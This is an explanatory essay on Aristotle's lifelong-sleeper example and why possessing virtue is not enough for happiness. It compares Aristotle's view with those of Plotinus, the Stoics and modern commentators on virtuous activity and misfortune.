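# Aristotle's lifelong sleeper: why possessing virtue is not enough for happiness

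## What Aristotle says about the sleeper

Aristotle (384–322 BC) uses the example of a lifelong sleeper to argue that having a good character is not enough to make a person happy. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he considers someone who has virtue but sleeps, or does nothing, all their life, and who also suffers the greatest misfortunes. He says nobody would call that person happy. The example takes up one sentence in Book I. It returns a few pages later without the misfortunes, and again in Book X, the last book, where Aristotle seems to have split it into two virtuous people, a sleeper who never uses their virtue and a sufferer who meets with disaster.

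*Eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness", means the best life for a human being, the end for which people do everything else, rather than a mood or a feeling. Aristotle reports that nearly everyone calls this end happiness and equates it with living well and doing well, but that people disagree about what it consists in. Some say pleasure, some wealth, some honour, and a sick man says health. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, Aristotle assumes that the highest good is desirable for itself, that it is not desirable for the sake of anything else, and that all other goods are desirable for its sake. The question of whether happiness is virtue is therefore whether virtue could be this highest good.

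Virtue (*aretē*) is excellence, either of character, such as courage or justice, or of intellect, such as wisdom. Aristotle treats it as a state (*hexis*, a noun from the verb "to have"), a settled condition that a person can have without using. J. A. Smith's introduction to *The Nicomachean Ethics of Aristotle* (2005) stresses that a virtue of character is a permanent state of the agent's self, not a passing feeling or a natural gift. A doctor still knows medicine while asleep, and exercises that knowledge when setting a bone. Aristotle calls this exercise activity (*energeia*). In *On the Soul* II.1, he compares waking to using knowledge and sleep to having it without using it. A sleeping person is therefore an obvious choice for his example of unused virtue.

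### The three passages

In I.5 Aristotle reviews the lives that people take to be best: the lives of pleasure, politics and contemplation. He says that active and refined people aim at honour. But honour depends more on those who give it than on the person who receives it, and the good ought to be a person's own and hard to take away. People also want to be honoured by good judges who know them, and for their virtue, as if to reassure themselves that they are good. So by their own standards virtue is better than honour, and perhaps it is the real goal of political life.

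Unlike honour, virtue is not bestowed by other people, and they cannot easily take it away. Aristotle still rejects it as "somewhat incomplete", in W. D. Ross's translation. A person can apparently have virtue while asleep or during "lifelong inactivity", and can also suffer the worst pain and misfortune. Aristotle says no one would call a man who lived like that happy, "unless he were maintaining a thesis at all costs". He then leaves the subject because he thinks current discussions have covered it well enough.

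Aristotle clarifies what he means by "incomplete" in I.7, where he describes a complete or final end as one that people always choose for itself and never for the sake of something else. People would choose every virtue even if nothing came of it, but they also choose it for the sake of happiness, and nobody chooses happiness for the sake of virtue.

By I.8 Aristotle has given his own definition, on which the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, and he is checking it against what people commonly say. Some say that happiness is virtue. He replies that his account agrees with theirs, since virtuous activity belongs to virtue, but that it makes no small difference whether one puts the best thing in possession or in use, in a state or in an activity. A state can be present and produce nothing good, as in someone who is asleep or idle in some other way. An activity cannot,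 because whoever is engaged in it is necessarily acting, and acting well. (The English text on mikrosapoplous.gr has "state of mind" for *hexis*, which a modern reader could easily take wrongly. The sleeper's courage is not something going through the sleeper's mind.)

Aristotle immediately adds a comparison with the Olympic Games, where the crowns go not to the most beautiful and strongest people but to those who compete, since the winners come from among them. A strong man who stays in the stands keeps his strength but wins no crown. An ordinary night's sleep is enough to show that a person can have a state without using it, so the passage doesn't depend on a whole life of sleep or on bad luck.

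Book X of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (*Ἠθικὰ Νικομάχεια*) returns to happiness after long discussions of virtue, friendship and pleasure. At the start of chapter 6, Aristotle recalls his earlier claim that happiness is not a state. If it were, he argues, it could belong to someone who slept all through life, living the life of a plant, or to someone who suffered the greatest misfortunes. If we cannot accept these results, he says, we must instead class happiness as an activity.

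The remark about plants is insulting, but it also has a basis in Aristotle's biology. In I.7 he set aside the life of nutrition and growth because humans share it with plants, and he was looking for what is peculiar to humans. In I.13, in the English translation in *ORIGINAL TEXT Nicomachean Ethics* (2008), he adds that the power of nutrition seems to be most active in sleep, when goodness and badness show least. On this view, a sleeping human is mostly doing what a plant does.

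### One person or two

Aristotle words the passages in Book I and Book X differently, and his argument is stronger in one than in the other, though readers often treat them as the same.

The sentence in I.5 is naturally read as describing one person who is asleep or idle and also suffers disaster. A single participle (*echonta*, "having") refers to the person who has virtue. Aristotle then adds misfortune with *pros toutois*, "in addition to these things", and gives his verdict on *ton houtō zōnta*, "the one who lives in this way". Ross's translation makes this a little less clear because its subject is "possession of virtue". Sleep, inactivity and misfortune can then look like separate things with which virtue is compatible, though Ross too ends with one man "living so".

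It is also uncertain what "all one's life" applies to in I.5. The Greek phrase, *dia biou* ("through life"), comes after the verb for being inactive, and the word order allows it to go with that verb alone or with the verb for sleeping as well. Ross takes it with being inactive alone, so on his reading Aristotle mentions sleep and lifelong inactivity in I.5, but not a lifelong sleeper. In X.6 the phrase clearly applies to sleep, because it stands directly after "the one who sleeps". Aristotle is summing up his earlier remarks there, which is some evidence that he meant the phrase to cover sleep in I.5 too, though he may have tidied up what he said earlier when he summarised it.

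X.6 also has two datives, each with its own article: *tō katheudonti*, "to the one who sleeps", and *tō dystychounti*, "to the one who has bad fortune". If Aristotle had meant one person in both conditions, he would normally have used a single article. The phrase about plants applies to the sleeper and comes before the sufferer is mentioned. So the passage very probably describes two people.

If the person in I.5 is both idle and ruined, everyone may agree that this person is not happy, but some may agree only because of the ruin. Even a philosopher who thought that a virtuous sleeper with good luck was perfectly happy could accept that verdict. Once Aristotle separates the sleeper from the victim of disaster, the sleeper has to count as not happy even without a disaster.

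The combined case is also a little odd, because it is hard to see how someone who never wakes could suffer distress. It is easier to see how they could suffer misfortune, since in I.10 Aristotle mentions the common belief that good and evil can come to a living person who is unaware of them, for instance through dishonour or what happens to their children. The "or" in I.5 also leaves room for a victim who is idle but awake.

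In I.5 Aristotle denies that virtue is happiness, without using the word "state" in that sentence, but in X.6 he denies that happiness is any state and does not name virtue. His "we said" in X.6 combines the example from I.5 with the distinction between state and activity from I.8. This conclusion is broader than the one he argued for in I.5, because it rules out merely having wisdom or knowledge, as well as merely having courage or justice.

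### The argument

Put in steps, and taking the two people of X.6 together with the virtue of I.5, the argument is this:

1. If happiness were virtue, every virtuous person would be happy.
2. The sleeper and the sufferer are virtuous.
3. Neither of them is happy.
4. So happiness is not virtue.

The argument is valid, and either person alone would be enough as a counterexample. Steps 2 and 3 also count against the sufficiency thesis, the claim that whoever has virtue is thereby happy, whatever else happens. Someone could accept that thesis even while holding that happiness and virtue are different things. The steps do not count against the view that happiness requires virtue, which Aristotle accepts.

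The sleeper is better evidence than the sufferer for Aristotle's later claim, in X.6, that happiness is an activity. The sleeper plainly engages in no virtuous activity, whereas the sufferer may engage in plenty and may be bearing the disaster with great courage. If the sufferer is not happy, that counts against identifying happiness with a state, but it seems to count equally against identifying it with virtuous activity alone. Aristotle answers, in his account of fortune, that great misfortunes hinder many activities.

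Step 2, if taken literally, conflicts with Aristotle's own theory of how people acquire virtue. He holds that they acquire virtues of character by habituation, that is, by repeatedly doing good actions, so someone asleep from birth would never have acquired any. The argument still works if the sleeper first became virtuous and then slept for the rest of their life. It also works if the case is hypothetical, as the verb in X.6 (*hyparchoi an*, "could belong") suggests. Aristotle is asking what would follow if happiness were a state. If having the state were all that mattered, it would make no difference how long the person went without using it, so the sleep could be of any length.

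The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Aristotle does not prove. He says only that nobody would call such a person happy (the verb is *eudaimonizein*, to pronounce someone happy). He thinks ethics has to proceed this way. In I.4 he says that the inquiry must start from what is known to us, which is why its students need to have grown up with good habits. In I.8 he adds that the facts harmonise with a true view and soon clash with a false one, and that opinions held by many people for a long time, or by a few eminent people, are unlikely to be wrong in every respect. A definition of happiness that counts a lifelong sleeper as happy clashes with the facts in this sense.

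But "no one" cannot be literal, because Aristotle reports in I.8 that some people identify happiness with virtue, and to be consistent they would have to call the sleeper happy. The clause about a thesis covers these people. The Greek is *thesin diaphylattōn*, "guarding a thesis". In the *Topics*, his handbook of debate, Aristotle gives *thesis* the special sense of a well-known philosopher's belief that runs against common opinion, such as Heraclitus's claim that everything is in motion. If he has that sense in mind here, his point is that someone might well call the sleeper happy, but would do so to protect a position. That judgement would come from the theory being tested, so it could not count as evidence for the theory.

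That is a fair complaint about someone who has no other reason to call the sleeper happy, but it does not refute someone who has one. Aristotle does not claim that denying step 3 is contradictory, and a philosopher with independent grounds for thinking that virtue is enough for happiness could answer that common judgement is mistaken about happiness, as it is about many things. The Stoics later argued roughly this about the sufferer. Against such an opponent, the example mainly shows that holding the view means calling the sleeper happy. I think most readers would find that hard to accept, but Aristotle's appeal to what everyone says cannot by itself show that this is reason enough to reject the view.

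### Sleep in the other ethical works

Aristotle also discusses sleepers in the *Eudemian Ethics*, which scholars widely take to be earlier than the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The best known, in I.5 (1216a), sleeps without waking from his first day to his last, for a thousand years or any number you like. Aristotle asks how that differs from living as a plant. He adds that children in the womb live in much the same way, since they sleep the whole time.

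This passage closely resembles the one in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, but it addresses a different question. Aristotle is asking what could make it worth choosing to be born, and he does not mention virtue. He has just said that only someone utterly slavish would choose life for the pleasures of food and sex alone, and he turns next to the pleasure of sleep. So the passage shows his low opinion of a life spent asleep, but not whether he thought a virtuous sleeper would be happy.

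The *Magna Moralia*, a shorter treatise whose authorship scholars dispute, is closer to the *Nicomachean* argument. It uses the example of a person who sleeps through life to show that happiness is an activity, since such a person is alive but is not living in accordance with the virtues.

Aristotle also uses the example of the Olympic crowns in *Eudemian Ethics* II.1. There the crowns go to those who win, not to those who could win but do not, whereas in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he speaks of those who compete. In the *Eudemian* chapter he also takes up an old puzzle about why good people are no better than bad ones for half their lives. He answers that everyone is alike when asleep, because sleep is an idleness of the soul and not an activity. The one exception is that good people have better dreams, so far as any movement still reaches the sleeping mind, unless illness or injury interferes.

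## Is it activity that the sleeper lacks? Aristotle and Plotinus

Aristotle thinks that the sleeper lacks activity, and that virtue without activity is at best a preparation for happiness. His main argument for this comes in I.7, between his remarks about sleep in I.5 and I.8. It starts from the idea of a function (*ergon*), a thing's characteristic work.

### The function argument

Aristotle says that the good of a flute player or a sculptor lies in their function, and that the same should hold for human beings if they have one. He thinks it would be strange if carpenters, cobblers, eyes, hands and feet all had functions but a human being as such had none. To find the human function, he sets aside nutrition and growth, which plants share, and then perception, which horses and cattle share. That leaves the life of the part of the soul that has reason.

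Aristotle notices that this phrase is ambiguous, because it could refer to having reason or to using it. He chooses using it, which he considers life in the more proper sense. A harper and a good harper have the same function, playing the harp, but the good harper plays it well. Doing something well means doing it in accordance with the virtue that belongs to it. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, and with the best and most complete virtue if there are several. Aristotle adds that it takes a complete life, since one swallow or one fine day does not make a spring.

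Aristotle excludes states from the argument when he resolves the ambiguity, which he does in a single clause. The example of the harper supports him a little, since a harper's function is to play and not merely to know how. But someone who thinks that happiness is a good character can reply that a human being is not a kind of craftsman. So even with the function argument, Aristotle needs the example of the sleeper, or something like it, at this point.

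Gerson (2012), in *Plotinus on Happiness*, raises two other objections. The first is that there may be as many human ends as human beings. The second is that if everyone who lives a human life performs the human function, it is unclear why a vicious person performs it any less than a virtuous one. Both are serious, but the second concerns whether the activity has to be virtuous. It does not support calling the sleeper happy, because the sleeper performs the function neither well nor badly.

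Aristotle gives a better reason for preferring use to possession in *Eudemian Ethics* II.1. Lee, in *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics*, reconstructs that chapter as a series of divisions, in which Aristotle repeatedly splits the goods that humans can achieve into two classes and keeps the better one. The steps that matter for the sleeper are roughly these:

1. The end of a thing is its function, and everything else good about the thing is for the sake of its end.
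2. So the function is better than the state it comes from.
3. Sometimes the function is a separate product, as a house is for the builder's art, and sometimes it is simply the use of the state, as seeing is for sight.
4. The function of the soul is to bring about living, which is a use and being awake.
5. The virtue of the soul has the same function, performed excellently.
6. So the activity of the soul's virtue is better than the virtue, and happiness, as the best thing, is that activity.

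An obvious objection to step 4 is that sleeping people are alive. Aristotle must mean living in the full sense, which again builds wakefulness into a premise. Steps 1 and 2 are more convincing. People learn medicine in order to treat patients, and a doctor who never treated anyone would have missed the point of the training. Courage is harder to fit into this argument. Nobody wants a war for the chance to be brave, and Aristotle says in X.7 that a man who set his friends fighting for the sake of the battles would seem bloodthirsty.

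He answers that war and politics aim at something beyond themselves, so the activities of courage and justice, though noble, are not the happiest. The happiest activity is contemplation, which people choose for itself alone and can keep up more continuously than any action. He supports this in X.8 by considering the gods, whom everyone supposes to be the happiest beings. It would be ridiculous to picture them returning deposits, facing dangers or giving money away, and insulting to praise them for having no bad desires. Yet everyone also supposes that they are alive and therefore active, since surely they do not sleep like Endymion, and contemplation is the only activity left for them.

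Endymion is the beautiful young man of Greek myth who sleeps for ever. In one version he chose this and never ages or dies, so his sleep involves no bad luck. A sleeping god, unlike a human sleeper, would not be running out of time. Aristotle still thinks it absurd that the best life could be like Endymion's. This argument will persuade only people who share the common belief about the gods, but for them it removes the suspicion that sleep is a misfortune only for mortals.

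### Could a sleeper have virtue?

Nobody who has slept since birth could have virtues of character, because people acquire them by acting. Aristotle says in II.1 that nature gives people only the capacity for these virtues. In II.4 he adds that a person acts justly in the full sense only if they know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a settled character.

If the sleeper became virtuous before falling asleep, the sleep must be long enough to rule out happiness but short enough for the virtue to survive, and there may be no such length. In II.2 Aristotle compares virtue with bodily strength, which too little exercise destroys. In I.10 he says that virtuous activities are more lasting than the sciences, and he suggests that we do not forget them because happy people engage in them so continuously. The sleeper does not engage in them at all. According to the Internet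 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle*, the word *hexis* means a condition in which something must actively hold itself. If thirty years of sleep would wear virtue away, an opponent can agree that the sleeper is unhappy and still maintain that virtue is enough for happiness.

The example seems better taken as a deliberately impossible test, in which virtue lasts unchanged through any length of sleep, or a god gives complete virtue to a newborn who never wakes. The test is fair because it grants the opponent everything the theory requires. But nobody has practice judging such cases, so a verdict on one should count for less than a verdict on someone we might meet.

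### Ordinary nights and whole lives

If happiness is activity, happy people would seem to stop being happy whenever they fall asleep. In I.13 Aristotle reports a saying, much like the old puzzle in the *Eudemian Ethics*, that the happy are no different from the wretched for half their lives. But the saying still describes some of the sleepers as happy. Aristotle can accept this if people count as happy because of their lives as a whole rather than what they are doing at a given moment.

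We can ask how much inactivity a happy life can contain by comparing three people who are virtuous by twenty and live to eighty. The first sleeps eight hours a night. The second does the same, but also spends twenty years in a coma. The third falls asleep at twenty and never wakes.

| Life | Years awake | Years asleep or in a coma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nights | about 53 | about 27 |
| Twenty years in a coma | 40 | 40 |
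| Asleep from twenty | about 13 | about 67 |

If a happy life had to be active in every part, the first person would fail, and so would everyone else. If only the quantity of waking activity counted, the second life would be exactly as happy as that of someone equally virtuous who slept normally and died at sixty, because both have forty years awake. That may be right if the coma comes at the end. It is harder to believe if the coma runs from thirty to fifty and the person wakes to find their children grown up and their work in other hands. Aristotle asks for a full term of years without giving a number, and he does not discuss gaps. (F. H. Peters's translation of I.10 has the happy man engaged in virtuous activity "with the least possible interruption", but Ross takes the same words to mean that he prefers it to everything else.)

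A night's sleep makes later activity possible, and the coma does not. Aristotle says in X.6 that people need relaxation because they cannot work continuously, so relaxation is for the sake of activity. Sleep fits this description well. On this reading, a happy life needs enough virtuous activity over enough of its length, and its inactive stretches must either serve the active ones or at least leave enough time for them. The first person can meet this requirement, and the second perhaps can, depending on the other forty years, but the third cannot. Aristotle says that children are too young for the actions that make people happy and that the young lack experience of life, so most of the third person's thirteen waking years hardly count. Aristotle might well doubt that anyone has full virtue at twenty.

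Rest may be worth more than Aristotle allows. Protasi (2025), in *The Value of Sleeping*, imagines a pill that gives people all the benefits of a night's sleep while they stay awake, and argues against taking it. They would lose the small pleasures of getting ready for bed and the closeness of sleeping beside someone. She thinks that taking the pill, creeping out of bed and returning before a partner wakes would not be equivalent to sleeping together. They would also lose the chance to withdraw from the world and be present without doing anything, which she values for its own sake. She quotes Socrates, who says in Plato's *Apology* that few days or nights are better than a night of dreamless sleep.

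None of this makes the sleeper happy. For most of the article, Protasi does not claim that the value of sleeping is even a necessary part of *eudaimonia*, and something can be good in a life without being enough for a good life. Much of the value she describes also depends on being awake at other times, since someone who never wakes has no bedtime and no demands to withdraw from. A lifelong sleeper would have only one good on her list in full, mere presence.

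### Plotinus's sleeping sage

Plotinus (c. 204–270 AD), the founder of Neoplatonism, taught in Rome and knew the Aristotelian tradition well. Zamora Calvo notes in *Happiness and Homonymy of Life in Plotinus* (2020) that Plotinus's classes read Aristotle's commentators and that Plotinus took the function argument as a starting point for his own account of happiness.

In *Enneads* I.4.9, Plotinus considers a sage, a perfectly wise man, whom illness or magic has left unconscious, as if asleep. Plotinus asks why this man should not still be happy if he is still wise. He adds that nobody subtracts the hours of sleep before saying that a man was happy all his life. Anyone who replies that the man is no longer wise is not answering the question, which was about a sage. This is a strong opening, because even if Aristotle says that nights count because of the days around them, he has to admit that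 a man can truly be happy at a time when he is exercising no virtue.

Plotinus next takes up the objection that a man who perceives nothing and does not exercise his virtue cannot be happy. He replies that a man can be wise without noticing it, just as he can be healthy or handsome without noticing it. Aristotle could accept this much, since he agrees that sleepers keep their states and denies only that having them is enough for happiness. Plotinus anticipates this response. He grants that happiness may be wisdom in activity, and answers that the sage's wisdom is always active.

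Plotinus holds that wisdom is a real being, not something that comes to a man from outside, and that its activity continues without a break when he is asleep or out of his mind. Plotinus calls it "a sleepless activity", hidden from only one part of the man. The body also grows without the man perceiving it, but that activity is not truly his, because he is his intellect and not his power of growth. He is therefore active whenever his intellect is active.

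In the next chapter of *Enneads* I.4, Plotinus explains how someone could fail to notice this. When the soul is calm, the intellect's activity produces an image in a lower part of the soul, like a reflection in a mirror, and the person becomes aware of thinking. If a bodily disturbance breaks the mirror, the image disappears but the thinking continues. In waking life too, someone reading intently is often unaware that he is reading, and a man acting bravely may be unaware that he is being brave. Plotinus concludes that awareness seems to blunt activities, and that they are purer and more alive without it. He replies in I.4.11 to critics who say that such a man is not even alive. They should start with a living sage and ask whether he is happy, without first diminishing his life.

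Plotinus need not mean that the sleeping sage's mind is blank. According to *How to Become Unconscious*, he ranks wordless experience above the ordinary kind and wants people to discard much of their present consciousness. Even so, his examples prove less than he needs. A reader absorbed in a story has stopped attending to himself but is still attending to the story. This is good evidence that an activity can go well without self-awareness, but no evidence that a person in deep sleep is doing anything.

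Plotinus bases this on his theory that part of every human soul has never come down into the body and never stops contemplating. Gerson contrasts this with Aristotle's view that embodied human beings contemplate only intermittently. In *On the Soul* III.5 Aristotle describes an intellect that never stops thinking, but scholars dispute whether it belongs to individual humans or to god, and he never uses it to argue that a sleeper can be happy.

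The theory must also explain what distinguishes a sleeping sage from a sleeping fool, if everyone has an ever-active intellect. According to Zamora Calvo, Plotinus answers that everyone is potentially happy, but only someone who identifies with this intellect is actually happy. It is unclear how this identification survives sleep. Gerson equates it with awareness of the intellect's activity, which the unconscious sage lacks. If it is instead a settled state that lasts through the night, then it does distinguish the sage from the fool, but Aristotle can again ask why having that state should be enough for happiness.

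Someone who accepts the theory will also judge the three lives differently. Zamora Calvo points out that happiness for Plotinus does not add up over time, because it belongs to the present moment as an image of eternity. If all three people were sages, they would be equally happy, including the one who fell asleep at twenty. Plotinus thus keeps Aristotle's link between happiness and activity but denies that the sleeping sage is inactive. Without the claim that the intellect is always active, he is left mainly with the argument from ordinary nights, which works best for sleepers who wake up.

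### Happiness as a finished condition

One could reply to Aristotle more directly that the sleeper is inactive but still happy, because happiness just is the possession of virtue. Whitton (2023), in *Purely Dynamic Eudaimonism*, calls this kind of view static eudaimonism. On the version he discusses, happiness is perfect virtue, a condition in which a person cannot fail to live well. He agrees with Aristotle that activity is what matters, but he wants a better argument than an intuition about the sleeper, and offers two.

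The first argument starts from the premise that a person's circumstances are good only in relation to how that person lives. If so, living well must itself be part of happiness, whereas the static view treats activity only as a way of getting or keeping virtue. If a god instantly made someone perfectly virtuous, then on the static view that person's life would be happy no matter how they handled the change. A defender of the view can reply that a perfectly virtuous person is bound to handle it well. Whitton answers that handling it well is still not part of what the defender calls happiness.

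This probably won't persuade someone who identifies happiness with good character, since they can reject the premise and say that circumstances are good only in relation to the character of the person in them. The sleeper is a harder case for them than the god's gift, because the sleeper isn't handling any circumstances. "Cannot fail to live well" now has to mean "would live well if awake". They must either accept that this is all happiness amounts to, or add that the person has to wake up, which gives up the static view.

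Whitton's second argument is that no one could reach the perfect condition. Exercising virtue, he argues, takes creative thought and so always develops the virtue further. Similarly, a concert pianist cannot really use their skill by repeating an old performance. People learn how to live from a finite number of experiences, and one more could always improve their understanding. Perfect virtue is therefore like a perfect circle, an ideal that nothing in the world fully matches. Whitton acknowledges that a strict rationalist, who thinks the content of practical wisdom does not come from experience, will not accept this.

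The argument works only against people who think happiness requires perfection. Someone who thinks a good but imperfect character is enough can accept the whole argument and still call the sleeper happy.

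## Does misfortune destroy happiness? Aristotle, the Stoics and Antiochus

Unlike the sleeper, the sufferer may still act virtuously, for instance by being generous with very little money or patient under torture. Aristotle therefore needs a separate argument to show that misfortune destroys happiness.

His difficulty is that these three claims cannot all be true:

1. Happiness is virtuous activity.
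2. A virtuous person who is awake goes on acting virtuously whatever happens.
3. Great misfortune can take happiness away from a virtuous person who is awake.

Aristotle says that happiness is virtuous activity and that misfortune can take happiness away. Modern readers disagree about how he avoids a contradiction. Some think he denies that a virtuous person can always act well, at least in the full sense, and others think he includes more than virtuous activity in happiness. The Stoics avoid the contradiction by denying that misfortune can take happiness away.

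### What Aristotle says about luck

Aristotle discusses external goods mainly in Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. These are goods outside the soul that depend partly on luck, such as friends, wealth and children, and in the wide sense they include health and good looks. In I.8 he says that happiness needs them because it is "impossible, or not easy, to do noble acts without the proper equipment". People use friends, riches and political power as instruments. He adds that lacking good birth, good children or beauty takes the lustre from happiness. A man who is very ugly, low-born, or alone and childless is not very likely to be happy, and perhaps even less likely if his children or friends are thoroughly bad, or were good and have died.

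In I.9 Aristotle mentions Priam, the king of Troy, who was rich and powerful until old age, when the Greeks killed his sons, destroyed his city and killed him. Aristotle says that nobody calls a man happy if he has had such luck and ended wretchedly. He does not say how virtuous Priam was, but in I.10 he asks what luck like Priam's would do to someone who was virtuous and happy.

I.10 starts from a saying of Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, that we should call nobody happy while they are alive, because their luck may still change. Aristotle replies that happiness depends mainly on virtuous activities, which are lasting. Small pieces of good or bad luck do not change whether a life is happy, but many great misfortunes spoil a blessed life, because they bring pain and hinder many activities. Even then, a person's nobility shows if they bear the misfortunes calmly from greatness of soul, and not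 because they feel no pain. Aristotle compares such a person to a good general, who makes the best use of the army he has, and to a shoemaker, who makes the best shoes he can from the leather he has.

He is blunter in VII.13, where he says that anyone who calls a good man happy while torturers break him on the wheel, or when he has fallen into great misfortunes, is talking nonsense, whether they mean to or not. His reason is that happiness is complete, and no activity is complete if something impedes it. Happy people therefore need bodily goods, external goods and luck so that nothing impedes their activities. He adds that too much good luck can also be an impediment.

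But Aristotle does not think that the virtuous sufferer is wretched (*athlios*). He argues in I.10 that activity determines whether a life is good or bad, and that a virtuous person never does anything hateful or mean. So a happy person can never become wretched, though they will not be blessed (*makarios*) if they have Priam's luck. Happy and wretched are opposites like hot and cold, so a person can be neither, and a virtuous Priam would be somewhere in between. By the same test, the sleeper is not wretched either, since they never act and so never do anything hateful.

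In I.9 Aristotle says that a man with Priam's luck ends "wretchedly", which I.10 seems to rule out, though perhaps a man can come to a wretched end without being a wretched man. In I.10 he also says that many great misfortunes can remove a man from happiness itself, and that the man recovers it, if at all, only after a long time and many splendid successes. This strongly suggests that a virtuous Priam would no longer be happy, even if "blessed" means something more than "happy".

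### Why external goods matter

Suppose a virtuous man of seventy has two grown children, both good people, who drown in a shipwreck. According to Aristotle, this may destroy his happiness, but it is less clear why.

One explanation is that good children are themselves part of happiness, so someone who loses them loses part of his happiness. Jimenez's *Aristotle on Enduring Evils While Staying Happy* lists Terence Irwin and Martha Nussbaum among the defenders of this kind of reading, and notes that Aristotle includes good children and good friends among the "parts" of happiness in *Rhetoric* I.5. But the *Rhetoric* is a handbook for speakers, and Aristotle may be giving them the popular view. Roche's *Happiness and the external goods* (2012) points to a sentence near the end of *Nicomachean Ethics* I.10, where Aristotle asks what prevents us from calling someone happy if, over a complete life,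 he exercises complete virtue and has enough external goods. This looks like a revised definition of happiness, with external goods added.

Brown, in *Wishing for Fortune, Choosing Activity*, argues that Aristotle never revises his definition and that happiness remains virtuous activity alone. Much of his case rests on the connecting words in I.8. Aristotle says that happiness needs external goods because noble action is difficult without them. He then explains that it is difficult because some of these goods are tools and the lack of others spoils blessedness. Brown argues that in the Greek, the spoiling of blessedness is a reason why noble action needs external goods, whereas many interpreters treat it as a separate reason why happiness needs them. He also thinks that Aristotle uses "needs" loosely here, as people do when they say they need a car to reach a campus ten miles away, though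 they could cycle. He says that in the sentence from I.10, Aristotle is asking when we may call a living person happy. To judge whether someone will go on acting well for a complete life, we have to know whether they will have the means.

Money is obviously a tool for generosity, but it is harder to see how having children makes a person's actions better. John Cooper suggested that good children, good birth and good looks give people the social standing and opportunities that the virtues normally require. Brown accepts this and adds a psychological explanation. In III.2 Aristotle distinguishes choice, which concerns what is in our power, from wish, which can also be for things outside our power, such as immortality or a particular athlete's victory. A good father values his children correctly, so he wishes for them to live, although he cannot choose that they will. If they drown, he grieves.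 Aristotle thinks virtuous people take pleasure in acting well, and grief spoils this pleasure. The father may still do everything he should, but he no longer does it wholeheartedly.

Hirji (2020), in *External Goods and the Complete Exercise of Virtue in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, thinks that Brown's explanation itself needs explaining. The father wished for his children to live because they were valuable, so their value should explain why losing them is bad for him. His grief is a response to that value. She objects on similar grounds to Cooper's view that Hector's death harms Priam because of what father and son would have done together. She also argues that courage is a problem for Cooper's view, because a political prisoner under torture has more opportunities to be brave than someone living in peace.

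Hirji bases her own explanation on *Politics* VII.13, where Aristotle says that happiness is the complete exercise of virtue. A judge who imposes a just punishment exercises virtue, but it would be better if no city needed punishments. Similarly, a good man will make noble use of poverty and disease, but blessedness lies in their opposites. Hirji concludes that people exercise virtue completely only when they aim at something good without qualification, rather than at the least bad option. A skilled shoemaker with only scraps of poor leather still shows skill, but her shoes are not as good as she is capable of making. Hardship alone does not prevent the complete exercise of virtue. A soldier who fights for his city's peace can achieve it, but one who faces certain defeat and fights only to avoid slavery cannot.

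On this reading, the father has lost the people he could act best towards, because helping a good child to be happy is good without qualification. He can still comfort his wife and bury his children, but this only makes a terrible situation less terrible. Hirji thus explains how he can behave perfectly and still fall short of happiness. But her account depends on how we describe the aim of an action. In Aristotle's example, a captain throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Hirji takes the end he achieves to be the destruction of the cargo, which is worth choosing only because the alternative is worse. But he is also saving his crew, which seems good without qualification. Hirji admits that it is hard to say which description Aristotle would choose. The same problem arises for the father, since comforting his wife is also an act of love.

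The readings differ about how the shipwreck affects the father's happiness before he hears about it. On the first reading, his children were part of his happiness, so he has already lost that part. On Brown's, his wish has failed, so his life is no longer blessed, but without grief his activity is much as it was before. On Hirji's, the effect depends on whether an action must achieve its end or merely aim at it, because the letters he is still writing to his children can no longer do them any good. She leaves that question open. Many people would say that something dreadful has already happened to him, which counts in favour of the first reading, or of Hirji's if actions must succeed.

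Jimenez thinks that misfortunes harm people both directly, through pain and loss, and indirectly, by preventing them from acting well. She asks whether a misfortune leaves room for noble action that can make up for the loss. A soldier who dies for his city loses more than almost anyone, but he acts nobly. Aristotle says in III.6 that a storm at sea or a fatal illness gives no such opportunity. Jimenez thinks that Priam was in a similar position, too old to do anything but endure the destruction around him. The father in the example can also do little but endure. But Aristotle also says that people can endure misfortune nobly, and he adds in III.6 that the brave man is fearless at sea and in illness too. So Jimenez's test works better if we ask how much room for noble action is left, rather than whether any is.

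### Socrates, the Stoics and Plotinus

Socrates comes close to the sufficiency thesis, that virtue is enough for happiness, in Plato's *Apology*, where he claims that nothing can harm a good man. In the *Euthydemus* he argues that wealth and health benefit only those who use them wisely. Aristotle agrees with the second claim. Jimenez points out that in *Eudemian Ethics* VIII.3 Aristotle says a foolish or unjust person gets no more good from wealth and honour than a sick person gets from a healthy person's food. But this does not establish the sufficiency thesis, because a virtuous person might still need wealth to be happy.

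The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, give a fuller argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antiochus of Ascalon*, they hold that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. Everything else, including health, wealth and even life, is indifferent, meaning that it makes no difference to happiness. Some indifferent things are still "preferred" because humans naturally seek them. Virtue consists in choosing rationally among such things, and the value lies in the choosing, not in getting what one chose. On this view, a Stoic father would be right to look after his children and prefer them to live, but if they drowned, he would have lost nothing good and his happiness would be unchanged.

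Graver (2016), in *Instruments and Impediments*, traces a long dispute on this point. The Peripatetics, Aristotle's later followers, developed I.10 into an argument that virtue is not sufficient for happiness because people need external goods to put it into action. The Stoics tried to refute this, and Graver thinks they had some success, though the debate also reveals tensions in their theory of action. In Letter 85, the Roman Stoic Seneca uses an example much like Aristotle's shoemaker. The sculptor Phidias worked in ivory and bronze, but given marble or something cheaper, he would have made the best statue it allowed. A wise person will likewise practise virtue in wealth if possible, and otherwise in poverty.

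Aristotle and Seneca agree that a good craftsman makes the best of poor materials, but they draw different conclusions about happiness. Phidias can show as much skill in cheap stone as in ivory, though the statue may not be as good. For Seneca happiness is like the skill, whereas for Aristotle it is more like the finished statue. Ordinary opinion favors Aristotle, since people who hope for a happy life usually hope for more than coping well with a bad one, though a Stoic can reply that they are hoping for the wrong thing.

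Plotinus discusses Priam in *Enneads I,4*, before he turns to the unconscious sage. His imagined opponent says that a sage might bear Priam's miseries bravely but would never choose them, and that a happy life must be one a person would choose. Plotinus replies that we want health and freedom from pain when we lack them but they hardly attract us once we have them, so they are necessities rather than goods and add nothing to happiness. This is fairly plausible for freedom from pain, but not for children, whom parents treasure while they are alive.

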